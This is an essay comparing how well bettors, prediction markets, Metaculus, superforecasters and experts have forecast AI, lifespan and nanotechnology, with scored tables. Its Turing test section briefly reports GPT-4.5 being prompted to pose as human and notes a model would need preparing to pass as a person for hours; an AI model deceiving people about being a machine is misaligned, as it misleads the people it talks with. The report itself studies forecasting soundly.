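In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out a demanding version. Three judges each interview a computer and three people for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in total. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it at least as human as two of the three people. The Manifold question *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* notes that only a test arranged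 by the Long Now Foundation can settle the bet.

*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) gives both men's arguments in full. Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that much of what they know about bodies, feelings and places never gets written down. He concluded that a machine that had scanned a library would be a kind of idiot savant, and that a smart judge would expose it by asking about ordinary human life. He also pointed to the AI companies of the 1980s, which had promised programs as good as human experts and mostly collapsed.

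Kurzweil split the problem into hardware and software. He estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion operations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 operations a second per connection, and said that ordinary silicon chips would reach that speed before 2020. The largest supercomputers reached it by 2013. For the software, he expected scientists to work out how each region of the brain operates, perhaps with scanners the size of blood cells, and to copy the principles into a machine, which could then educate itself by reading all human literature.

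Reading was enough to bring machines most of the way to passing the test. Companies trained language models on enormous amounts of text without first learning how the brain works, and the blood-cell-sized brain scanners Kurzweil expected do not exist. Kurzweil was right that a machine could learn from books what Kapor thought books did not contain, or at least learn to write as if it had. But he was wrong about how machines would get there, even if he wins the bet because he was right about the date.

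The bet appears to be still open as of December 2026. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego, people chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which had been told to adopt a human persona. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Fooling a determined judge for two hours would be much harder. When the organizers of another contest announced in 2014 that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed, Kurzweil himself rejected the claim and published a transcript to show why, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In October 2025, 525 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett, 2020).

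Some of the remaining doubt is about preparing and holding the test, and has little to do with what AI can do. Companies generally train their models to admit to being machines, so someone has to prepare one that will pose as a human for hours. The foundation also has to hold the test before the deadline.

### A wager that runs until 2150

Steven Austad and S. Jay Olshansky bet on human lifespan privately, outside Long Bets. Austad, then at the University of Idaho, is a biologist who studies ageing. Olshansky proposed limits on life expectancy that demographers have argued over since 1990. According to Kelly's short history of betting, printed with *Wanna Bet?*, Austad wins if anyone born in 2000 is still alive on January 1, 2150. Olshansky bet that someone alive in 2001 would reach 130 but that nobody would live longer. A panel will decide, and the winner's heirs will collect.

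Both men are credentialed experts on ageing, and they disagree by 20 years about the oldest age that people already born will reach. Forecasting a 150-year life therefore does not show that someone is an amateur. It is too early to tell which of them is right, because the record is still 122 and people born in 2000 are only 26.

The prize depends on another bold forecast, about investment returns. Kelly reports that each man put $300 into a trust fund and that they expected the prize to top $500 million. Growing $600 into $500 million over 150 years takes a return of about 9.5% a year. At the 7% that Gwern assumes for shares, the heirs would get about $15 million.

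The futurist Peter Schwartz made almost the same forecast on Long Bets, but his argument was weaker because it confused life expectancy with maximum lifespan. He said that the average lifespan had nearly doubled in a century, from about 45 to 85, and that doubling it again would give 170.

Scientists' bets about their own fields can also go badly wrong. More than 400 scientists joined a pool at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on the number of genes in the human genome. By 2002 their guesses ran from 27,000 to 312,000. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, guessed 73,210, and Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, guessed 48,011. Later counts settled at about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so every guess was too high. Because everyone estimated the same number, the pool shows an error shared by the whole group, which a bet between two people could not show.

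### Bryan Caplan's winning streak

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, probably has the best-known betting record of any blogger. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* reports that he won 23 of 23 bets. Most were about politics and economics, and Caplan usually bet that something dramatic would not happen. After 14 wins, he argued in *What a Bet Shows*, on Bet On It, that a single win could easily be luck, but that someone with a record like his "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment".

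The streak is less impressive if Caplan was likely to win each bet. The chance of winning all 23 would be about one in 8 million if each bet were a coin toss, but 31% if he had a 95% chance each time. Caplan could decline any bet, and readers who commented on his record pointed out that nobody knows how many he declined. They also complained that he was betting on the status quo against silly claims.

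The odds of a bet help to separate skill from caution. Staking $a to win $b is profitable on average only if the chance of winning is greater than a ÷ (a + b). Caplan (2016) lists a bet in which he staked $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not become president. That bet makes sense only for someone more than 99.5% sure, so winning it is almost no evidence of skill. Winning at even odds is more impressive, and according to a post on Econlib, where Caplan blogged, his average bet was fairly close to even. He seems to have been very good at finding people who would bet too much on dramatic events. That is a skill, but it tells us little about how he would do if someone else chose the questions.

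Caplan denies that he just sides with the consensus, which he describes in *Why I Win* (Caplan, 2016) as usually "innumerate and paranoid" on interesting questions. He was lucky with at least one bet, made in 2008, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but took so long to leave that Caplan won by about 30 days, as a commenter on Bet On It noticed.

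AI looks likely to end Caplan's streak. In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his economics midterms, he made an even-odds bet with Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the Metaculus question about Kurzweil, that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. One exam doesn't settle the bet, but it is hard to see how Caplan can avoid losing. Betting against dramatic change had worked for him in politics because institutions move slowly, but AI was improving quickly.

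In 2022 Barnett and another researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, had offered a bet against people who expected human-level AI very soon. They would win if at most one of a list of AI milestones occurred by the end of 2025. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them expected to lose and said that simply extrapolating past trends would have warned them. Barnett was more optimistic about AI than Caplan but less optimistic than the people on the other side of the 2022 bet, and each bet reflects only one of those comparisons.

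### Odds on the Mathematical Olympiad

Members of LessWrong list their wagers in the site's *Bets Registry*. In one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky lost $25 by betting that physicists would not have firm evidence of the Higgs boson by 2014. He did better in a disagreement with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress in AI, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps more likely, and they wanted a question on which their views led to different predictions.

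Christiano and Yudkowsky chose to forecast whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. In early 2022 Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

This was a modest win for Yudkowsky. The result was at least twice as likely on his numbers as on Christiano's, so it should at least double a neutral observer's odds that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster on this question. If no AI had reached gold, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84), taking each man's stated limit as his forecast.

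Yudkowsky and Christiano published probabilities, so their forecasts can be scored. At the stated limits, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. If they had instead made an ordinary bet at a price of, say, 12%, Yudkowsky could have staked $12 against Christiano's $88, and both would have thought the odds favorable. Yudkowsky would have collected the $88, and the bet alone would not have shown that he, too, had thought a gold medal unlikely.

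## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

A bet at fixed odds records only which side each person took. If anyone can buy or sell the same bet at any time, its price moves as people trade and serves as a running forecast. Robin Hanson's "idea futures" were markets of this kind.

In 1994 an informal technology discussion group at the University of Calgary came across one of Hanson's articles. According to *A real marketplace of ideas*, a 1995 newspaper report, two of its members got approval from their employer, the Alberta Research Council, to build a trial version. Midas Oracle's *Prediction Markets Timeline* lists six founders and dates the opening to September 22, 1994. Players on the site, later renamed the Foresight Exchange, traded with play money. Anyone could propose a claim, and an independent judge decided whether it had come true. Hanson's web page *Idea Futures* reports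 more than 1,500 players and more than 200 questions.

Many of the early players were probably Extropians or nanotechnology enthusiasts. In *Status of Idea Futures Project*, Kittlitz (1999) told the Extropians' list that the founders had presented the project at Extro-2, an Extropian conference. The Foresight Institute, which has no formal link to the exchange, used the same software at its meetings. Its *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) describes a market where members could "put their money where their mouths were" on future technologies.

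### From a price to a probability

A contract on the exchange pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 20 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 30% chance expects an average payout of 30 cents and will want to buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% will want to sell, which pushes it down.

The price in a prediction market depends on how much people trade as well as on what they believe. Gwern's *Prediction Markets* recommends the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that a trader's money grows as fast as possible in the long run. If a contract costs c dollars and pays $1, a trader who believes the probability is p stakes a fraction (p − c) ÷ (1 − c) of their money. For example, a trader who believes the probability is 60% stakes 20% of their money when the price is 50 cents.

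If every trader follows this rule, the price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by how much money each has. For example, if one trader has $300 and believes the probability is 30%, and another has $100 and believes it is 10%, the price settles at 25 cents. The first trader stakes $20 on the event and the second stakes $60 against it, which together pay for 80 contracts. If the event does not happen, the first trader is left with $280 and the second has $120, so the more accurate trader gains influence over the next price.

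Prediction markets work less well when many traders are fans of the outcome. Gwern remembers contracts on Ron Paul winning the 2008 Republican presidential nomination trading at about 10 cents, a price Gwern thought ludicrous, and suspects that Paul's many admirers in technology kept it high. A prediction market on molecular assemblers could easily have the same problem.

### The 2001 accuracy test

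In *The Power of Play* (2000), Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues tested whether prices on the Foresight Exchange and a similar game about films worked as probabilities. There was reason to doubt it because the players competed only for entertainment and bragging rights, and economists often distrust experiments that don't pay their subjects. *Science* published a short version as a letter in February 2001.

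The researchers grouped contracts by price and counted how many came true. About one in five of those priced at around 20 cents did, according to NEC Research Institute's *The power of play* (2001), a press release from the lead author's employer. Discover's *Shares of Julia Roberts closing up nine points* reports that about 80% of claims priced at 80 cents came true. In their letter, the researchers asked whether science policymakers could trust such prices and answered "To an extent, yes", in a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Idea futures in Science*.

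That is good calibration, but only over short periods. The exchange was about six years old, so the study could not include any contract that had run for longer. The study also pooled claims on very different subjects, so if players overpriced nanotechnology and underpriced something else, the errors could have cancelled out.

The press release also gave the current prices of three open contracts, all of which we can now score.

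| Claim | Price in early 2001 | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed discovery of the Higgs boson by 2005 | 0.77 | No, discovered in 2012 | 0.59 |
| Cure for HIV by 2005 | 0.14 | No | 0.02 |
| Moon base by 2025 | 0.50 | No | 0.25 |

For the contract on the Higgs boson, a particle physicists predicted in the 1960s, the squared error is (0.77 − 0)², or 0.59. The average for all three contracts is 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. Three contracts are far too few to overturn the result of the larger test, and 23% of 77-cent contracts would fail even in a perfectly calibrated market.

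The Higgs price was also defensible at the time. In late 2000, experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had shown hints of the particle just before the laboratory shut down the collider they used. Specialists disagreed about whether the particle would be found, so there was no single expert forecast to compare with the market's. *Scientific wagers* mentions a $100 bet from December 2000 between two physicists, Gordon Kane, who expected researchers to find the Higgs, and Stephen Hawking, who did not.

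The exchange's claims about AI, ageing and nanotechnology would be better evidence of how well enthusiasts forecast, but nobody seems to have published a full account of how they turned out. The payout on one nanotechnology claim was to depend on the year in which someone won the Foresight Institute's Feynman Grand Prize, which requires, among other things, a working robot arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide. Nobody is known to have won the prize, so any bets on an early date were wrong.

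### Why distant dates suit markets badly

Suppose a real-money market sells a contract that pays $1 at the end of 2060 if a molecular assembler exists by then. A trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would need to invest only about 19 cents today to have $1 in 34 years (1 ÷ 1.05³⁴ = 0.19). So even if such a trader is certain that assemblers will exist, they should pay no more than about 19 cents, which a naive reader would take for a 19% chance.

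There might not be a price at all. To pay the winner $1, the market has to collect $1 from the two sides combined. Someone certain of "yes" and someone certain of "no" would each offer at most 19 cents, or 38 cents between them, so they could not trade even though they disagree completely. Paying interest on the stakes would fix this. Play money has no interest rate, but a player who ties it up until 2060 can't use it on claims that will be settled next month, where a good forecaster can build a reputation.

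Small errors are especially hard to correct. If a ten-year contract costs 5 cents when the true chance is close to zero, a skeptic who sells it has to put up 95 cents to make 5, a return of about 0.5% a year. Few skeptics will bother, while a handful of believers may be happy to buy. The price can therefore stay at 5 cents for years, and for a speculative technology the difference between a 5% chance and almost none matters a lot.

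Markets on distant technologies also attract few traders. One play-money market, *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take for*, covers the time from superintelligence to Drexler's assembler. It closes in 2070 and has had about ten traders. It puts the probability that an assembler arrives 181 to 365 days after the superintelligence at 51%, but the probability for 91 to 180 days at only 1.5%. Nothing known about assemblers could justify such a sharp difference, which looks more like the result of one trader's large stake that nobody has bet against.

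Traders betting on an outcome in 2060 can sell as soon as the price moves their way, but then they profit from guessing what other traders will think next year. This is useful if opinion follows the evidence. Otherwise, it mostly rewards following fashion. A trader who is right about 2060 while everyone else stays wrong is paid only in 2060, and only if the market is still operating.

### How Metaculus has scored on AI

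The forecasting site Metaculus avoids some of these problems by not having users place bets. Users enter a probability or a range, which they can revise, and the site scores them on accuracy. It publishes the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It has also calculated the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result away from 50%.

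*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) looked at 41 questions about whether an AI development would happen by a given date. It used the forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. The median forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent and the forecasts correct, the chance of so few happening would have been only 2.5%. But the questions were not independent, because a slow year for AI affects many of them at once, so Dillon considered this weak evidence that the forecasters were too optimistic.

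The community's Brier score was 0.203. Giving every development a 27% chance, the share that actually happened (11 of 41), would have scored slightly better, at 0.196. That forecast requires hindsight, but the comparison suggests that the forecasters had trouble telling the more likely developments from the less likely ones. The conditions were also easier than those for forecasting human-level AI, since every question had a horizon of less than a year and the median was 77 days.

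Dillon found a clearer fault in the community's forecasts on 16 questions that asked for a number. Only two results fell inside the range to which the community had given a 50% chance, when about eight should have. The misses did not come from a consistent lean, since eight of the 16 results showed faster or riskier progress than expected and eight showed the opposite.

Seven of the 41 questions that asked for a date had been settled, and six of those events came earlier than the community predicted. Events that happen early are settled first, so these results make the community look more cautious than it was. Dillon therefore also checked the five events that the community had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then, and only two had.

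In 2023 Metaculus published an analysis of its AI forecasts, partly to answer a claim that they were "near chance". On 64 yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182, where lower is better. Metaculus's analysts pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time on such questions. They are right, because a forecaster who correctly says 30% should expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. But a score that high also means that many of the forecasts were too close to 50% to be much help to someone making plans.

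The site did better on 88 questions about quantities or dates. It scored these by averaging the Brier scores for every possible cut-off ("will the result be below 10? below 11?"). The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. An even spread is a weak baseline, since almost anyone could rule out part of the range. A forecast that extended the recent trend would have been harder to beat.

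Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

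That makes it hard to say whether the Metaculus crowd is "optimistic about AI". The answer depends on the mix of questions, and some had little to do with AI progress. According to the analysis, one measure of computing power mostly covered supercomputers used for scientific simulations, some of which lacked the type of chip AI usually runs on.

### The community's date for general AI

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes their requirements and early history. The weaker version requires a single system that can, for example, do the math section of an American college entrance exam and explore all 24 rooms of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger version also requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning and to control a robot well enough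 to assemble a car from instructions.

The table gives the community's median dates. The later ones come from copies of two companion Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020).

| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
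| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Winter 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In 2022 the community's date for general AI was close to 2060, the date AI researchers gave in the survey by Grace and colleagues for machines outperforming people at every task. Over about the next year, the researchers' date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the community's moved about 26 years earlier. The definitions differ, so the dates don't compare well, but the shifts compare better because both groups were reacting to the same news. The community's new date looks better than the researchers' in light of what AI has done since, though it is still a forecast.

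If 2031 is about right, the community's forecast in 2022, only a year earlier, was a quarter of a century too late. Some of the shift to 2031 may also come from new people joining, since The Decoder reports that the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747.

Since then the dates have moved much less, and not always in the same direction. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks Metaculus alongside well-known individual forecasters. During 2025, Metaculus and several of the others moved to later dates, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. FutureSearch's author admits to having a sense of which way the next revision will go, but a forecaster who expects to revise in a particular direction should already have done so.

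The weaker question was still unresolved after January 2026, so the median forecast from 2023 was too early. The miss may reflect the question's requirements more than the state of AI. By late 2026 AI systems were proving famous theorems, but the question requires one system to pass every test on the list, including the video game, and somebody has to run those tests and publish the results. The stronger question has about 1,900 forecasters, and in mid-2026 the middle half of the community's probability on Metaculus ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

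### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

Hypermind, a French-run forecasting company, has a very good general record. The company's own report, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), covers 1,141 play-money markets over 12 years. Prices differed from the actual frequencies by about one percentage point on average. On yes-or-no questions, the markets had a Brier score of 0.11, compared with 0.38 for always predicting "no", so the forecasters were not just betting on the status quo. (The report's figures are twice as high because its scoring counts both outcomes.) But only 4% of the markets were about science, technology or health.

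In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, used Hypermind for a contest on AI benchmarks. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach by June 30 of each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
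|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognizing images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%, so the forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points, but the actual gain was 43. They had not expected a score of 50% until 2025, a timing error of about −3 years. Both the MATH and MMLU results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions, so their forecasts were overconfident. They did better on the other two benchmarks, though they slightly overestimated progress on the altered images.

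Luck made the MATH result look worse, because Google announced the 50.3% score on the day the forecasts came due. If it had announced the score a day later, the error would have been much smaller. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety worked without that limit and still gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% by 2026, four years after Google's result.

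Todd (2026), who made this kind of error with other benchmarks, suggests a reason for it in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Steady progress often multiplies a low score instead of adding to it, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the next gain to be another two points will make a forecast that is much too low.

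### When the crowd did better than the experts

Steinhardt was an expert with a relevant research record, and his group had created the MATH benchmark. In 2021 he was surprised that Hypermind's forecasters expected AI to score more than 50% on it by 2025, which he thought was aggressive. The forecasters badly underestimated progress, but by less than he did. He believed most machine-learning researchers would have done worse still, though none of them had written down a forecast. He recalled someone telling his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

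The next year Steinhardt published his own forecasts. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th percentile, both well within the range he expected. The Metaculus community's forecasts from the same date were similar and slightly better. Hypermind did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU, even though its forecasters had an extra month and could read Steinhardt's reasoning. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing techniques would already give 74.2%.

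Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. This is one of the few rankings to compare a crowd with credentialed experts on nearly the same questions, but it is shaky. It rests on two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was grading himself. The tournament had asked about 2024 instead of 2023, so he judged its experts by how well their forecasts matched Metaculus's forecasts from a year later. This makes it hard to show that anyone was better than Metaculus.

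His change of mind about experts is probably more reliable. In 2022 he had judged them by hallway conversations. When experts had to give numbers, with a small reward for accuracy, they did fairly well. Experts' casual remarks are therefore a poor guide to their forecasts, and the same caution applies to enthusiasts' forum posts.

Metaculus also did better than Hypermind, most likely because it attracts people who follow AI closely. One participant in the Hypermind contest thought its traders were less informed, and also blamed the way the site displayed current scores, which may have pulled uninformed forecasters' predictions toward those scores. On this evidence, a crowd can match or beat experts when the date is near, the result is measurable and many members already know the latest results.

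The best-informed forecasters sometimes have to abstain. The same participant skipped the MMLU question in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament because they had learned GPT-4's result months before the public. Some readers thought forecasts should include inside knowledge, but others replied that using it would break a promise of secrecy. As more AI progress happens inside companies, public forecasters may miss some of the best evidence.

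Direct comparisons with experts are very rare. The Foresight Exchange study, the Metaculus analyses and Hypermind's 1,141 markets had no expert forecasts on the same questions. These studies show that crowds often beat simple guessing, which is a much easier standard than expert forecasts.

### Open forecasts on ageing and nanotechnology

Metaculus users have also forecast longer lives, though in much smaller numbers for most questions. These forecasts, all unresolved, are from June 2026 and come from the page for the Metaculus question *By 1 January 2067, will any medical interventions for healthy adults extend* and its list of similar questions.

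| Question | Community forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will a treatment for healthy adults add at least 25 years to average lifespans by 2067? | 53% | 107 |
| Will someone born before 2001 live to 150? | 28% | About 1,600 |
| When will lifespan rise by more than 0.75 years per year? | September 2063 | 72 |
| Will there be radical life extension within five years of AGI? | 53% | 98 |
| When will dogs have a life expectancy of 30 years? | November 2073 | 37 |

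This community is more cautious than Aubrey de Grey, who gives even odds of longevity escape velocity by the late 2030s. Its date for a slower rise in life expectancy, 0.75 years per year, is about 25 years later. Its question about whether someone will live to 150 is nearly the same as the bet between Steven Austad and S. Jay Olshansky. The community puts the probability at 28%, which favors Olshansky's side but is still high for an age 28 years above the present record.

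Much of the hope for radical life extension seems to depend on AI. The community gives even odds of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by November 2030 and a 53% chance of radical life extension within five years of AGI. If both questions use the same definition of AGI, and the 53% still holds if AGI arrives early, this implies at least a 27% chance of radical life extension by late 2035 (0.5 × 0.53). However, the two forecasts come from groups of very different sizes, and few people may have checked whether they are consistent.

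The 150-year question has many forecasters, but it can't be graded for decades. The oldest people alive in 2026 could not reach 150 before the late 2050s, and the youngest who qualify would do so in 2150. Metaculus users have no money locked up, but they must wait as long for their points as traders do for their money.

Molecular nanotechnology has attracted even less attention. A Metaculus essay on the subject says that no laboratory is developing nanorobots and that Drexler's version may be impossible. Its forecasts, of 70% and 95%, concern a cancer treatment in which a laser heats gold-coated particles. It also says that Smalley's objections remain unresolved, a claim that the carbon experiments in Ottawa have made harder to defend. Metaculus does not seem to have a widely followed question on when the first assembler will exist. That leaves the play-money market with about ten traders,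 which gives odds on how long an assembler would take after a superintelligent AI but no date for either.

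## Tournaments and panels that put the same questions to different groups

The fairest way to compare two groups is to ask both the same questions at the same time and score their answers by the same rule. Differences in wording, time horizon or strictness of grading then cannot explain why one group looks better, as they might in a comparison of Kurzweil's predictions with Kahn and Wiener's. Someone else also chooses the questions, so forecasters cannot build a good record by making only easy predictions.

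Few studies have put the same technology questions to different groups, and nearly all of those compare credentialed experts with superforecasters rather than with enthusiasts. Superforecasters, like enthusiasts, are mostly volunteers, but they volunteered to forecast elections, wars and recessions, and many have no special interest in technology. These studies therefore compare experts with skilled forecasters from outside the field, and provide only indirect evidence about enthusiasts.

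### Where superforecasters got their reputation

The idea that skilled amateurs beat experts comes from research on world politics. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock then spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 professional commentators and advisers. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported that simple statistical rules, such as extending a recent trend, were more accurate than the professionals. The professionals were also little more accurate inside their own specialism than outside it.

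From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament on world events. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the tournament showed that tracking accuracy can identify people and methods that do much better than simple baselines. The top 2% of forecasters in a given year became the first superforecasters. They stayed accurate in later years, so they had not just been lucky.

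The clearest comparison in that research was between superforecasters and other volunteers. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters' combined forecasts scored better than regular forecasters' (0.146 against 0.195, where lower is better). This doesn't show that superforecasters are better than people with a degree or a job in the subject.

The best-known comparison with professionals used a prediction market among American intelligence analysts, who could see classified information. The tournament's best combined forecast was more accurate than the analysts' market. But the tournament used a more elaborate method to combine forecasts, so the volunteers' skill may explain only part of its advantage.

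Skill at forecasting politics may not carry over to technology. Typical tournament questions were whether a country would enter a recession in the next year or whether a president would win re-election. A generalist can look up how often such things happen and adjust the estimate, but in 2022 there was no comparable record of computers winning gold medals in mathematics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, accepts that experts are often poor forecasters in their own field, but warns that superforecasters' skill does not necessarily transfer between fields either. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* finds only limited evidence that this skill extends to technical subjects or to distant dates.

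### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of whether superforecasters' skill carries over is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or threats to human survival in general. Its questions ranged from AI test scores in 2024 to human extinction by 2100.

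*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's main stages. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the combined teams debated again and submitted new forecasts. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For questions too distant to wait for the outcome, they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say.

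The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060 and the median expert in 2046. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

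Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Hadshar found that the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38% over the tournament, while the spread of AI experts' dates grew by 35%. The format probably didn't help. In comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from anonymous teammates and having forgotten the subject by the time they came.

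Some superforecasters and AI experts gave inconsistent answers about the distant future. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median forecasts were a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 15% and 5%. An event cannot be less likely to happen by a later date, so at least some respondents in each group must have contradicted themselves. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, so people may have answered quickly. Still, the inconsistency is a reason not to read much into small differences between the groups' long-range forecasts.

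### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute compared how much probability each group had given to what happened on four measures of AI progress. MATH and MMLU are the benchmarks from Steinhardt's contests, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' odds ÷ superforecasters' |
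|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The Olympiad was the biggest surprise. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). If we treat the Olympiad as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, both far worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored.

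The Olympiad also allows a rare comparison with someone from an enthusiast community. Eliezer Yudkowsky had put the chance at more than 16%, about twice the experts' figure and seven times the superforecasters'. This is one person's forecast, which he published because he disagreed with Paul Christiano, so it is only weak evidence that enthusiasts might have done better than either group.

The four AI results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because they all depended on language models improving faster than almost anyone expected. Anyone who was generally more optimistic about AI in 2022 would have done better on all four questions. Multiplying the four ratios in the table makes the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' numbers as on the superforecasters', but this overstates the experts' lead because it assumes the questions were independent.

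Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a later survey in which the median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close to the actual results. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. The forecasts were too low on tests of hacking and computer use, and too high on a test of fixing software.

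### Hydrogen and carbon capture

On climate technology, the experts were again more hopeful, and this time it made them less accurate.

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

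The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The superforecasters were closer on both questions.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. More questions about AI benchmarks would probably have favored the experts, and more about green technology would have favored the superforecasters.

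Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical member scored about as well as someone at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So people who knew or cared about forecasting these subjects did better than people who didn't, though the kind of specialist hardly mattered.

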